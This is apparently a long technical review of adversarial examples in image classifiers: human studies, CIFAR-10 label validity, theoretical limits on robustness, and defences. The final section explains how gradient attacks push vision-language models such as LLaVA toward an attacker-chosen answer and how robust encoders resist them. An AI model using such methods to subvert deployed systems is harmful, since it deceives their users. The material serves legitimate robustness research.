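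Perturbations made with robust networks affect people much more. Elsayed and colleagues allowed a change of 32/255 per pixel value, and people who had less than a tenth of a second to look made a few more mistakes. Gaziv and colleagues used about 20/255 per value with longer viewing, and changed about nine answers in ten. The experiments also differed in the number of answer options and the choice of pictures, but these differences can't explain the whole gap, because perturbations made with a standard network had almost no effect on the same participants in the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues.

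### Invalid images in the CIFAR-10 test

The CIFAR-10 test assumes that a perturbation of up to 8/255 never changes an image's true label. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this with their best network, which classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly under AutoAttack. The other 2,629 images included about 630 that the network got wrong even without an attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that also accepts images, labelled the attacked versions of all 2,629 and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people had no time limit and later labelled the unaltered versions as well.

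An adversarial image is invalid if people no longer accept its original label. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or one gave it with high confidence. This rule left 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the whole test set. In 39% of them, most labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had in effect drawn a different object. In the rest, no object was clearly recognisable.

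The more widely quoted figure of about 10% includes ordinary labelling mistakes. On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly. If they had labelled the other 7,371 images perfectly, their accuracy on the full test would be 90.46%, an error rate of 9.5%. But they also mislabelled more than a tenth of the 2,629 images before the attack, so roughly a third of that error rate is unrelated to the perturbations. The 7.3% figure is therefore a better estimate of how many images became invalid, although it still depends on the judgement of three colleagues who knew they were looking at attacked images.

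Invalid images put a ceiling on the benchmark score. Imagine a classifier that always gives the label most people would give. If an attack turns a horse into something that people call a dog, this classifier will answer "dog", and the test will count that as a failure. With 727 such images, it could score at most about 92.7%. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore also calculated scores without the invalid images:

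| | All test images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best network of Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Removing these images is only a temporary fix, because an attack on a different network would produce different images. If that network's vision were closer to people's, the attack would probably produce more invalid images, because the changes that affected the network would also affect people. The ceiling could therefore fall as networks become more human-like. Bartoldson and colleagues would prefer a new kind of attack that produces only valid images. The figure for people is close to the plateau in their scaling laws, but this may be a coincidence, because those laws use no information about human vision.

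The ceiling explains only part of today's failures. The network also misclassified 1,902 images that the labellers judged valid, which is 19% of the test set and more than twice the number of invalid images.

Other tests provide weaker evidence. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that attacks within 8/255 on the multi-resolution ensemble fairly often changed what people saw, but it gives no count from a human experiment. For ImageNet, the results of Gaziv and colleagues suggest that attacks within the usual budget of 4/255 change what people see less often. That budget allows a perturbation with an L2 length of at most 6.1, and their attacks needed a length of 9 before more than a tenth of people's answers matched the attack's chosen label.

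### Ignoring changes that matter

A classifier can also fail by keeping its answer when a perturbation changes an image's true label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues examined this failure, called excessive invariance, in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). An ordinary adversarial perturbation instead changes the network's answer but not the true label.

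Drawing a white bar 16 pixels long across the top of a handwritten 1 turns it into a 7. The L2 length of this change is √16 = 4, the same budget that Mądry and colleagues used for their altered digits. A network that keeps its answer under every perturbation of length 4 must call this 7 a 1, and a robustness test with that budget would count the wrong answer as correct.

Under the L-infinity budget of 0.3 commonly used for MNIST, a bar added to the black background of a 1 can only be dark grey, at 30% of full brightness. A person might still see a faint 7. The robust network of Mądry and colleagues would probably ignore the bar because it erases dark pixels, which partly explains why it correctly classified 89.3% of test digits under their strongest PGD attack at this budget.

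When the perturbation budget is too large, adversarial training encourages a network to keep the original label even after the attack has made the image look like a different object. Tsipras and colleagues wrote that training against perturbations large enough to change the true class would be impossible.

A CIFAR-10 network that scored 99% at 8/255 would have to give the original label to some images in which people see something else. The standard test would not reveal this error, because it treats the original label as correct for every perturbed image. Researchers would need a second test that counts a changed label as correct when people also see a different object.

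Training with a moderate perturbation budget seems to teach a network to ignore changes that people also ignore. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a method that alters a photograph as much as possible while keeping a network's response the same. People recognised the altered photographs more easily when they came from an L2-robust ResNet-50 than from a standard one. Too large a budget risks excessive invariance, where the network ignores changes that matter to people, and the best budget probably depends on how close together the classes are.

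### Where robust networks and people disagree

If attacks on robust networks also change what people see, robust networks might categorise pictures much as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this with pictures designed to make two robust networks disagree. They used four of the most robust ImageNet networks, which form six pairs.

For each picture, they assigned a different target class to each network, such as "lion" to one and "race car" to the other. They then searched for a picture that gave both networks high confidence in their own target:

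maximise log p₁(lion) + log p₂(race car)

The pictures came from BigGAN, a generative network that turns a list of numbers into an image, so they usually contained something like an object. The search used no gradients. In each of up to 500 rounds, it tried 22 lists of numbers and moved towards the more successful ones. Eight target classes and six pairs of networks gave 336 combinations, and the three best pictures from each made a set of 1,008.

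Sixty people took part, and ten of them judged each picture. They chose between the two target classes without a time limit and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The table shows how often the networks' answers matched an individual participant's choice.

| Prediction | Agreement with a participant's choice |
|---|---|
| Four networks, on pictures made with them | 48.6% to 51.3% |
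| The same four, on pictures made with the other three | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks, on all pictures | 60.7% to 73.2% |
| Majority of the nine other participants, on all pictures | 85.9% |

For each of the four networks' pictures, a person's choice matched that of the majority of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the pictures were not hopelessly ambiguous. The networks did no better on pictures that all ten people labelled the same way, matching their label 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. The networks were also near chance when participants were certain of their answer.

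The four networks had to average about 50% by design, because the two networks shown each picture give opposite answers, so each human choice agrees with exactly one of them. But the individual scores could have differed widely. If one network had categorised pictures as people do, it would have scored about 86%, and the other three would have averaged about 38%. Reznik and colleagues confirmed in simulations that a human-like network would have scored 85.5% to 87.9%, far above what any of the four actually scored.

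The 17 other networks provide a fairer estimate of typical agreement because the researchers did not use them to make or choose the pictures. These networks agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often. Reznik and colleagues conclude that researchers should not expect better RobustBench scores alone to bring networks closer to human judgement.

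These findings are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues, who started from real photographs and followed the gradient of a single network. The gradient often led towards features that people also use, such as the shape of a fish. Reznik and colleagues required a second robust network to resist the change, which removes many of the features that robust networks share and leaves those that only one network relies on. In an earlier study that they cite, on digits and CIFAR-10 images, people tended to agree with the robust network when it disagreed with a standard one. Robust networks thus seem closer to human vision than standard networks are, but they still differ from it in ways that an optimiser can find.

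The pictures also lay outside the region that adversarial training covers. The training directly shapes a network's answers only for images within the budget of a training photograph. A BigGAN picture halfway between a lion and a race car may be far from every such photograph, so the networks' disagreement with people about these pictures doesn't show that they lack robustness within the budget.

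### An unequal comparison

People had an advantage over the networks in all the experiments with attacked images. An attacker can follow a network's input gradient, but nobody can compute one for a person, so researchers have to compute the perturbation on a network and test whether it also fools people. Transferred attacks are much weaker than direct ones, even between networks.

Gaziv and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by comparing people with a second network that the attack had not targeted. It had the same design and training as the attacked network but started from different random weights. People typically needed a perturbation about twice as large to make as many mistakes as the second network. This might mean that people are twice as robust, or that the second network resembled the attacked one more closely than people did, so the attack transferred to it more easily.

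The disagreement study gives a rough idea of how much being the target matters. The same four networks agreed with people about 50% of the time on pictures made with them, and 65% to 72% of the time on pictures made with other networks. The people were never the target. Reznik and colleagues note that individual people may have their own weaknesses, which stay hidden because designing a picture against one particular person is so hard.

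Elsayed and colleagues raised the same problem in 2018. They offered two explanations for why people resist attacks when they have time to look. The brain's many feedback connections, which most image classifiers lack, may make people more robust. Or people may be just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that attacks on a network without such connections can't find. Later experiments have not settled which is right. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that the 90.46% human accuracy on CIFAR-10 has the same weakness, because the attack targeted their network and not the people.

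Veerabadran and colleagues describe a 2020 study that came closer to a direct attack. In it, Yuan and colleagues used brain recordings to train a network to imitate face-selective neurons in macaques, then used the network to alter pictures. Both monkeys and people responded as the network predicted, but the alterations were easy to see.

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, made the method more precise and the changes subtler. On the first day of each experiment, they recorded from about ten sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, while the monkey looked at photographs. Overnight they fitted a network to the recordings and used it to design small changes to new photographs. On the second day they showed the monkey the altered photographs.

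The alterations had the intended effect at the chosen sites and much less effect at the others. One site fired between 54 and 294 times a second for ordinary photographs, and an average of 514 times a second for the altered ones. In tests with more complicated targets in three monkeys, the effect was strong but smaller than the network had predicted. The researchers described the alterations as nearly imperceptible. Each photograph needed its own alteration, because the network predicted that adding a single fixed pattern to every photograph would have no overall effect. Reznik and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Prince and colleagues, in which adversarially trained networks controlled the activity of primate neurons better than standard networks did.

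These experiments show that a monkey's visual neurons can respond strongly to small, well-chosen changes to an image. The 2025 experiments measured firing rates, not whether the monkeys saw a different object, so they don't show that such a change would alter a monkey's decision, let alone a person's.

An attack that doesn't use gradients could in principle target one person, by making small changes to a picture and keeping those that affect the person's answers. Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that works this way, may run a network 5,000 times for one image. A person answering once a second would need almost an hour and a half to give that many answers, and would remember the original picture. They would also give only a label each time, while the network returns a precise score for every class.

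## Do mathematical limits stop classifiers from becoming more robust?

Several theorems prove that small adversarial perturbations exist for every possible classifier, but they assume that images spread widely through the space of all possible pictures. Photographs don't, so none of these theorems rules out a classifier that resists perturbations of the usual sizes. Other results show that robust learning can take more training images and larger networks than ordinary learning, but they don't show that it is impossible.

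### Concentration of measure

The theorems rely on a fact about high-dimensional space called concentration of measure. On a three-dimensional sphere of radius 1, a strip that runs from the equator to 0.1 north of it covers 5% of the surface. In 500 dimensions, the same strip covers about 49%, which is nearly the whole northern half.

The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1 on this sphere. With 500 coordinates, each square is typically about 1/500, so each coordinate is typically about 0.045 from zero. The height above the equator is one of those coordinates, so almost every point lies close to the equator. Any direction can serve as north, so the same is true of every equator.

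Now suppose that a classifier gets 1% of the points on this sphere wrong. The errors are farthest from the other points, on average, when they all sit in one cap around a pole. The height of a random point roughly follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.045, and 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. The cap therefore starts at a height of only 0.10, and a typical point near the equator is about 0.1 away from an error. In n dimensions,

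average distance to the nearest error ≤ about Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate) ÷ √n

where Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Doubling the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 would mean cutting the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 600,000.

### Two concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proved this bound and tested it on an artificial dataset. One class lies on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. A classifier that compares a point's distance from the centre with 1.15 classifies every point correctly.

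A small ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. PGD still found errors, even when it had to stay on the sphere where it started. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error PGD found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. Even if the network misclassified only one point in ten million, the average distance to the nearest error could be at most about 0.23.

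Random testing is therefore a poor way to look for such errors. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton and Zhou (2023) also found that random noise is inefficient both for detecting adversarial perturbations and for training against them.

A second network shows how the errors arise. Its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, so Gilmer and colleagues could check each of the 500 axes. The classifier is perfect only if every half-axis is between 1 and 1.3 long. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 were outside that range, yet the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. For a random point, the effects of the axes that are too long and too short cancel out. An attacker moves the point along these axes so that their effects add up, much as the sign attack does with the weights of the linear cat classifier.

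With 50 million training points, the same network got all 500 axes right and had no adversarial perturbations left. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that gives a nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data. The bound links robustness to the error rate, so it doesn't limit a classifier that makes no errors.

Classifiers also have more room to improve on real images than on the spheres. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of errors for MNIST that covers 1% of the digits but lies an average L2 distance of 6.59 from the digits. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was 1.3. This network could therefore have been about five times as robust without making fewer mistakes. The constructed errors are so distant because the digits vary mostly along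 a few directions, and errors at the far end of one of those directions are a long way from most digits.

### Theorems about every classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument from spheres to pictures whose n values lie between 0 and 1. Choose any classifier and any class that it assigns to at most half of all possible pictures. In L2, the share of that class's images that the classifier either gets wrong already or gets wrong after a perturbation of length ε is at least

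1 − U · exp(−2πε²) ÷ (2πε)

U measures how concentrated the class is, as the highest density of its images relative to an even spread over all possible pictures. If the class were pure random noise, U would be 1, and a perturbation of length 1 would be enough for 99.97% of its images. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, that perturbation changes each value by less than 5/255.

The guarantee disappears quickly as U rises. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation of length 1.74. At that length, the formula gives no guarantee once U exceeds about two billion. U reaches two billion for a class if just 31 of the 3,072 values in its images stay within half of their range and the rest are random. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so real classes are far more concentrated than this. Shafahi and colleagues also note that their result for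 images is much weaker in L-infinity, the norm that most defences use.

"Are adversarial examples inevitable?" uses enlarged MNIST digits to separate the effect of dimension from the effect of how concentrated the image distribution is. Replacing each pixel with a two-by-two block of identical pixels quadruples the number of values but adds no information. The paper proves that the L2 perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier then exactly doubles. The L2 length of the image also doubles, so the perturbation stays the same size relative to the image. Higher resolution therefore doesn't make the task fundamentally harder to defend, although the standard networks trained for the paper did become easier to fool.

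CIFAR-10 images have about as many pixel values as 56-by-56 images of digits, yet networks trained on CIFAR-10 were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute much of this difference to the greater complexity of CIFAR-10 images. They call the question in their title ill-posed. The limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images.

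Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, made a different assumption: that a smooth generative network produces the images from lists of random numbers. Smooth means that a small change to the list changes the picture only a little. If no class contains more than half of the images, at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/2L²)

of them lie within a distance η of an image that the classifier labels differently. L is the most that the picture can change per unit of change in the list. With η = 2L, the share is 83%. For a generator with many inputs and a small L, that distance is short compared with the length of a typical image.

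They estimated the limit for CIFAR-10 with a generator that takes 100 random numbers as input. For a quarter of the images, any classifier must have an adversarial perturbation no longer than 10% of the image's L2 length. If the image's values have a root mean square of 0.5, that is about 13/255 per value, which people can usually see. The corresponding figure was 0.02% for a standard network and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one, so the adversarially trained network was ten times as robust but still had only a fiftieth of the robustness that the limit allows.

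This theorem applies to any way of assigning labels, including human vision. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if small perturbations don't fool people, a smooth generator with a great many inputs cannot accurately model natural images.

### How far apart are the classes?

If an image of a cat and an image of a dog had nearly identical pixels, no classifier could be robust on both. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the L-infinity distance between the closest images from different classes in four datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

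| Dataset | Budget | Closest two training images from different classes | Closest test and training images from different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

These figures leave out a handful of duplicated or very noisy images. A robust classifier is possible if the classes are more than twice the budget apart, and all four datasets meet that condition. The smallest gap between classes in CIFAR-10 is 54/255, so in principle a classifier could label every training image correctly at budgets up to 27/255. The budget listed for Restricted ImageNet is unusually small, but the gap is also more than twice the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255.

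Yang and colleagues proved this with a simple classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class. If the classes are at least 2r apart, an image of a cat is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 2r from the dogs. A perturbation smaller than r leaves it less than r from the cats and more than r from the dogs, so the classifier still labels it a cat.

The proof shows that a robust classifier exists but not how to learn one. The classifier needs an image's distance to every possible cat image, and a training set contains only some of them. A new cat image could be closer to a dog image in the training set than to any cat image in it. The choice of norm also helps the proof, because two images are far apart in L-infinity if they differ strongly in even one pixel value.

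Even when the gaps between images in a dataset are large, meaningful images can lie between them. Attacks within 8/255 have changed some CIFAR-10 images enough that people label them differently, and the classifier in the proof would keep the original label for those too. It would sometimes disagree with people despite scoring perfectly on the standard test.

### More data

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that this can take far more training examples than ordinary learning.

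One study used two classes with opposite patterns. In one class, for example, an image's first value averages +1 and its second −1, and in the other class the signs are reversed. Random noise much larger than the pattern is added to every value. With 3,072 values and a noise standard deviation of 4.7, a learner who has seen a single labelled image can use it as the weights of a linear classifier and be right about 99% of the time, because the classifier combines weak evidence from all 3,072 values.

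The weights contain the noise as well as the pattern, and an attacker can exploit both. A change of about 0.26 to each value is enough to bring a typical image to the boundary. If the learner averages 25 images, most of the noise cancels and the attacker needs a change of about 0.88, compared with 1 if the weights were perfect.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that any learning algorithm needs more examples for robustness than for ordinary accuracy. For a fixed L-infinity budget, the number needed for robustness grows roughly as √n, where n is the number of values in each input, while one example is enough for ordinary accuracy. The result does not predict how many photographs a real dataset would need.

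The number of extra examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every value is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers still need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 needs hardly any extra, because rounding erases small perturbations. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, which helps explain why robust networks did well on them so early.

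Schmidt and colleagues suggested that CIFAR-10 might be too small to train a standard network robustly. Later defences made large gains by training on synthetic images, which supports this suggestion.

### More parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a similar result about the size of the network. A function that fits its training data closely must have a Lipschitz constant, or maximum slope, of at least roughly

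√(number of images × dimensions per image ÷ number of weights)

A network with about as many weights as training images may be able to fit the labels, but only with a steep slope. To keep the slope moderate, it needs about as many weights as there are numbers in the whole training set, which is about 154 million for the original 50,000 CIFAR-10 images.

The proof assumes that the labels are partly random and that the network fits some of that randomness. Concentration of measure makes a function with a gentle slope nearly constant over most of the data, so any one such function is extremely unlikely to match the random part of every label. For N images in d dimensions and a slope of at most L, the probability is at most about exp(−Nd/L²). A network with p weights can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, so p must be at least about Nd/L² for one of them to be likely to fit.

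Bubeck and Sellke also made what they called a highly speculative estimate for real datasets. They assumed an effective dimension smaller than the number of pixels, because photographs vary in far fewer independent ways, and estimated that a good robust ImageNet network would need at least 10 to 100 billion weights. Robust ImageNet networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion weights, and LipNeXt, the certified network from 2026, has two billion.

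Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) extends the law to data with weaker concentration, under an extra condition on the network's capacity. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes an extension to the loss functions that classifiers normally use. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a weaker requirement for any data within a bounded region. It also identifies a case in which no number of weights can keep the slope moderate, but only when the number of training examples grows faster than exponentially with the dimension.

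Apart from that extreme case, these theorems set a minimum network size. Reaching it doesn't guarantee robustness, and a network that stops training before it fits the random part of the labels can avoid the requirement. The results are consistent with a 2018 guess by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that adversarial training would work given enough network capacity and data. Zack M. Davis (2024) quotes the guess in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

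### Non-robust features

The theorems on data and parameters don't explain why standard networks learn such fragile decision boundaries. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that fragile patterns in images help with ordinary classification. They define a feature as any number computed from an image, and call it useful if it correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is non-robust if a small perturbation can destroy or reverse that correlation. Fur and ears are fairly robust features, while a faint texture might be non-robust and still predict the class well.

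They tested this with a training set that looks mislabelled to people:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a target class, such as "cat".
2. Add a small perturbation that makes a standard network label the image "cat".
3. Save the image, which still looks like a dog, with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these images only, and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

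If adversarial perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new one would learn nothing useful from them. Its accuracy was far above chance, which is 10% for CIFAR-10:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, each class always given the same wrong target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

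The last row is the harder test. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns from the visible shape will call real dogs cats, so the new network could do well on ordinary photographs only by relying on the perturbations.

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and altered it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the training image. A new network trained on the altered images, without adversarial training, had good accuracy on clean test images and some robustness to attacks.

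When Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), the new network kept only 2.0% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the altered images still contained non-robust features.

Crawford and colleagues also showed that some adversarial perturbations, which they call bugs, are quirks of one network. They compared the attacked network with four others that differed only in their random starting weights. A perturbation that hardly affects the other four probably doesn't use a feature of the data. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, bugs made up a sizeable share of the successful attacks at small budgets, while most attacks at larger budgets used non-robust features.

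Perturbations designed not to transfer ("bugs") were also fragile. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, about 86% of the images attacked with them went back to their original label, compared with 4.5% of those attacked with ordinary PGD.

The two causes, non-robust features and bugs, need different remedies. In ordinary training, a network learns to use any feature that predicts the label, including non-robust ones, unless the training method or the data penalises them. Adversarial training penalises them, which may reduce clean accuracy because some of the discarded features were useful. Bugs don't help predict the label, so removing them should reduce accuracy less. Crawford and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights around which the loss is flat, protects specifically against bugs. Adversarial training protected against both.

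### How many images does a network call a cat?

Salvatore and colleagues proposed a geometric explanation of adversarial examples in 2026. A network confidently labels a huge variety of images "cat", and most of them look like noise to people. If those images fill nearly all of image space, every image of a dog is close to one that the network labels "cat".

To sample these images, they started with a picture of uniform random noise and followed the gradient that raises the probability of "cat", keeping every value between 0 and 1. They stopped when the probability passed 90%. After collecting up to a million such images per class, they measured how many directions the images vary in:

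effective dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance along one of the main directions of the sample. Two directions with equal variance give a dimension of 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give only 1.2.

They also tested CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned pictures that scores how well an image matches a text. For CLIP, they replaced the 90% probability with a similarity of 0.6, about twice what a real photograph of a cat scores against a short description of it.

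| Network | Values per image | Effective dimension, images the network accepts | Effective dimension, natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| CLIP, 32-by-32 images of a cat | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

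The full-size CLIP result was about the same for "a photo of a bedroom" as for a string of random letters. CLIP did not learn from a fixed list of classes, so the pattern isn't limited to ordinary classifiers.

A simplified model links dimension to distance. Suppose the accepted images form a d-dimensional ellipsoid inside a D-dimensional space, with an average radius R (a root mean square). The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

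(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

The squared difference between two random values from 0 to 1 averages 1/6, so two random CIFAR-10 images, each with 3,072 values, have an expected squared distance of 3,072/6 = 512. The ellipsoid extends in d of the D directions, so a random image still has to move in the other D − d to reach it. The second term accounts for random images that lie beyond the ellipsoid's edge. In a numerical example, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

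The model predicts that images accepted by more robust networks should have a lower effective dimension and lie farther from a random starting point. Salvatore and colleagues found both patterns across 18 CIFAR-10 networks and the same trends on ImageNet. In the most robust networks, starting from noise produced recognisable images of horses, dogs and deer for a few classes with dimensions of about 80 to 140.

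### Does high dimension cause the vulnerability?

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks cannot become robust without reducing this dimension. Their evidence is a correlation, part of which may come from the sampling method. A tiny change to a noise image is enough for a standard network to confidently classify it as a cat, so the finished sample is still almost pure noise. A million images of pure noise would score about 3,063 on the same measure, close to the 3,060 they found. For ImageNet, pure noise would score about 131,000. A high dimension is therefore partly a sign that the gradient steps were short, which is expected when a network is not robust.

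The effective dimension also describes how the samples spread, not the true dimension of the set they come from. If a network is more than 90% confident about an image, it stays above 90% after a small enough change to any pixel. The full set of images above 90% therefore has as many dimensions as an image has pixel values, even for a robust network.

The simplified model doesn't explain why the best networks are still vulnerable. Its first term, a squared distance, is already 470 at 250 dimensions and rises only to 510 at 10 dimensions, so lowering the dimension to match natural images would bring little further benefit. A squared distance of 470 is a distance of about 22. Attacks within 8/255 move an image a distance of at most 1.74, yet they still defeat the most robust CIFAR-10 networks on about a quarter of test images.

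These lengths differ so much partly because an attacker only has to make a wrong label score highest, while the sampling continues until the network's confidence reaches 90%, a level robust networks seldom reach even on ordinary test images. Gradient ascent also isn't designed to find the nearest accepted image, so the distances it gives are upper limits on the distance to that image.

Starting from noise is less of a problem for comparisons between networks. When Salvatore and colleagues started instead from natural images of other classes and targeted the "truck" class, the distances were slightly shorter but strongly correlated with those from noise. They reported this check for only one class.

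Considerable robustness is possible at a high dimension, since one of their own networks kept 43.2% accuracy under attack although the dimension of its classes ranged from 1,397 to 3,016. Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by training networks with a penalty on the effective dimension and no attacked images, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did with curvature, and then measuring the networks' robust accuracy.

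## Are large vision-language models any harder to fool with small image changes?

A vision-language model takes in an image and a written question and answers in text. For an attacker who has the weights, an ordinary vision-language model is no harder to fool than a standard classifier, and adversarial training helps both about equally. Companies keep the weights of the leading commercial models secret, so attackers have to compute perturbations on other networks, and they usually allow larger changes to the image.

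### From pixels to words

Much of this research uses LLaVA-1.5, an open model with three parts:

1. An image encoder, taken from CLIP, cuts a 336-by-336 picture into 576 patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers.
2. A small network called a projector converts each list into a token, the form in which a language model receives words.
3. The language model reads the image tokens and the question, then predicts the answer one word (or piece of a word) at a time.

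The loss adds up over the words of an answer:

loss = −Σ log P(word t | image, question, earlier words)

If the correct answer has two words, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the loss is about 0.33. If an attack lowers the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.3, the loss rises to 3.5.

Vision-language models output discrete words, but gradient attacks still work on them. The attacker fixes the wording of an answer in advance. The probability of that answer is differentiable with respect to the pixels, so backpropagation yields the input gradient and PGD works as before. The attack can make the correct answer less likely or an answer of the attacker's choice more likely.

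The attacker can also ignore the language model and change the image until the encoder's output resembles its output for another picture. This change doesn't depend on the question asked about the image. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) found that even attacks computed through the whole model do their damage mainly in the encoder.

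### Ordinary and adversarially trained encoders

Defences therefore concentrate on the encoder. A method called FARE fine-tunes CLIP on attacked ImageNet photographs so that its output stays close to the original CLIP's output for the unaltered photograph. The new encoder can then replace the old one in a finished model. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, instead trained an encoder called ΔCLIP from scratch on attacked images and their captions, using almost six billion examples. They built LLaVA models around it, and in one version they also trained the whole model on attacked images.

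The table shows answer accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, and CIDEr caption scores on COCO, a photograph collection. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches those written by people.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Answers, no attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | Captions, no attack | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| FARE | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 |
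| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 |
| ΔCLIP, whole model trained on attacks | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 |

Ordinary CLIP fails as completely as a standard classifier, which is unsurprising because it also matches a huge variety of noise-like images to the same text. The robust encoders come close to robust classifiers. When Wang and colleagues classified ImageNet photographs with ΔCLIP, it kept 60.0% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255, compared with 35.4% for FARE and 0% for ordinary CLIP. The best ImageNet classifiers keep about 62% at that budget, but they were tested with the full AutoAttack, whereas Wang and colleagues used only two gradient attacks.

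ΔCLIP is larger than the other encoders in the table, which may explain part of its advantage. Malik and colleagues compared encoders of the same size. Under their strongest attack at 8/255, LLaVA's COCO caption score was 1.6 with ordinary CLIP, 17.9 with FARE and 53.1 with an encoder adversarially trained at large scale on images and captions. Training data and method therefore make a large difference even between encoders of the same size.

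Lighter fine-tuning gives smaller gains. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports an average robust accuracy of 38.4% for a small CLIP encoder at a budget of only 1/255. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports a newer method that improved answer accuracy at 8/255 by 1.4 percentage points over FARE.

Adversarial training of the whole model works only if the encoder is already robust. When Malik and colleagues tried it with ordinary CLIP, the average caption score on unaltered images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under the strongest attack was still zero. Wang and colleagues' attempt produced a model that didn't work at all. In Malik and colleagues' default setup, this training changed the projector and language model but not the encoder, so it couldn't repair the part the attack damages most.

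Malik and colleagues also tried adding random noise to each image before passing it to an ordinary LLaVA model. This raised scores under attack from near zero to about the level of robust models, even when the attacker averaged gradients over many noisy copies. But they found that the noise did not protect against a fully adaptive white-box attacker, so they recommend it only against attackers who know less. Many defences that randomise a classifier's input have also failed against adaptive attackers.

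### Newer open models

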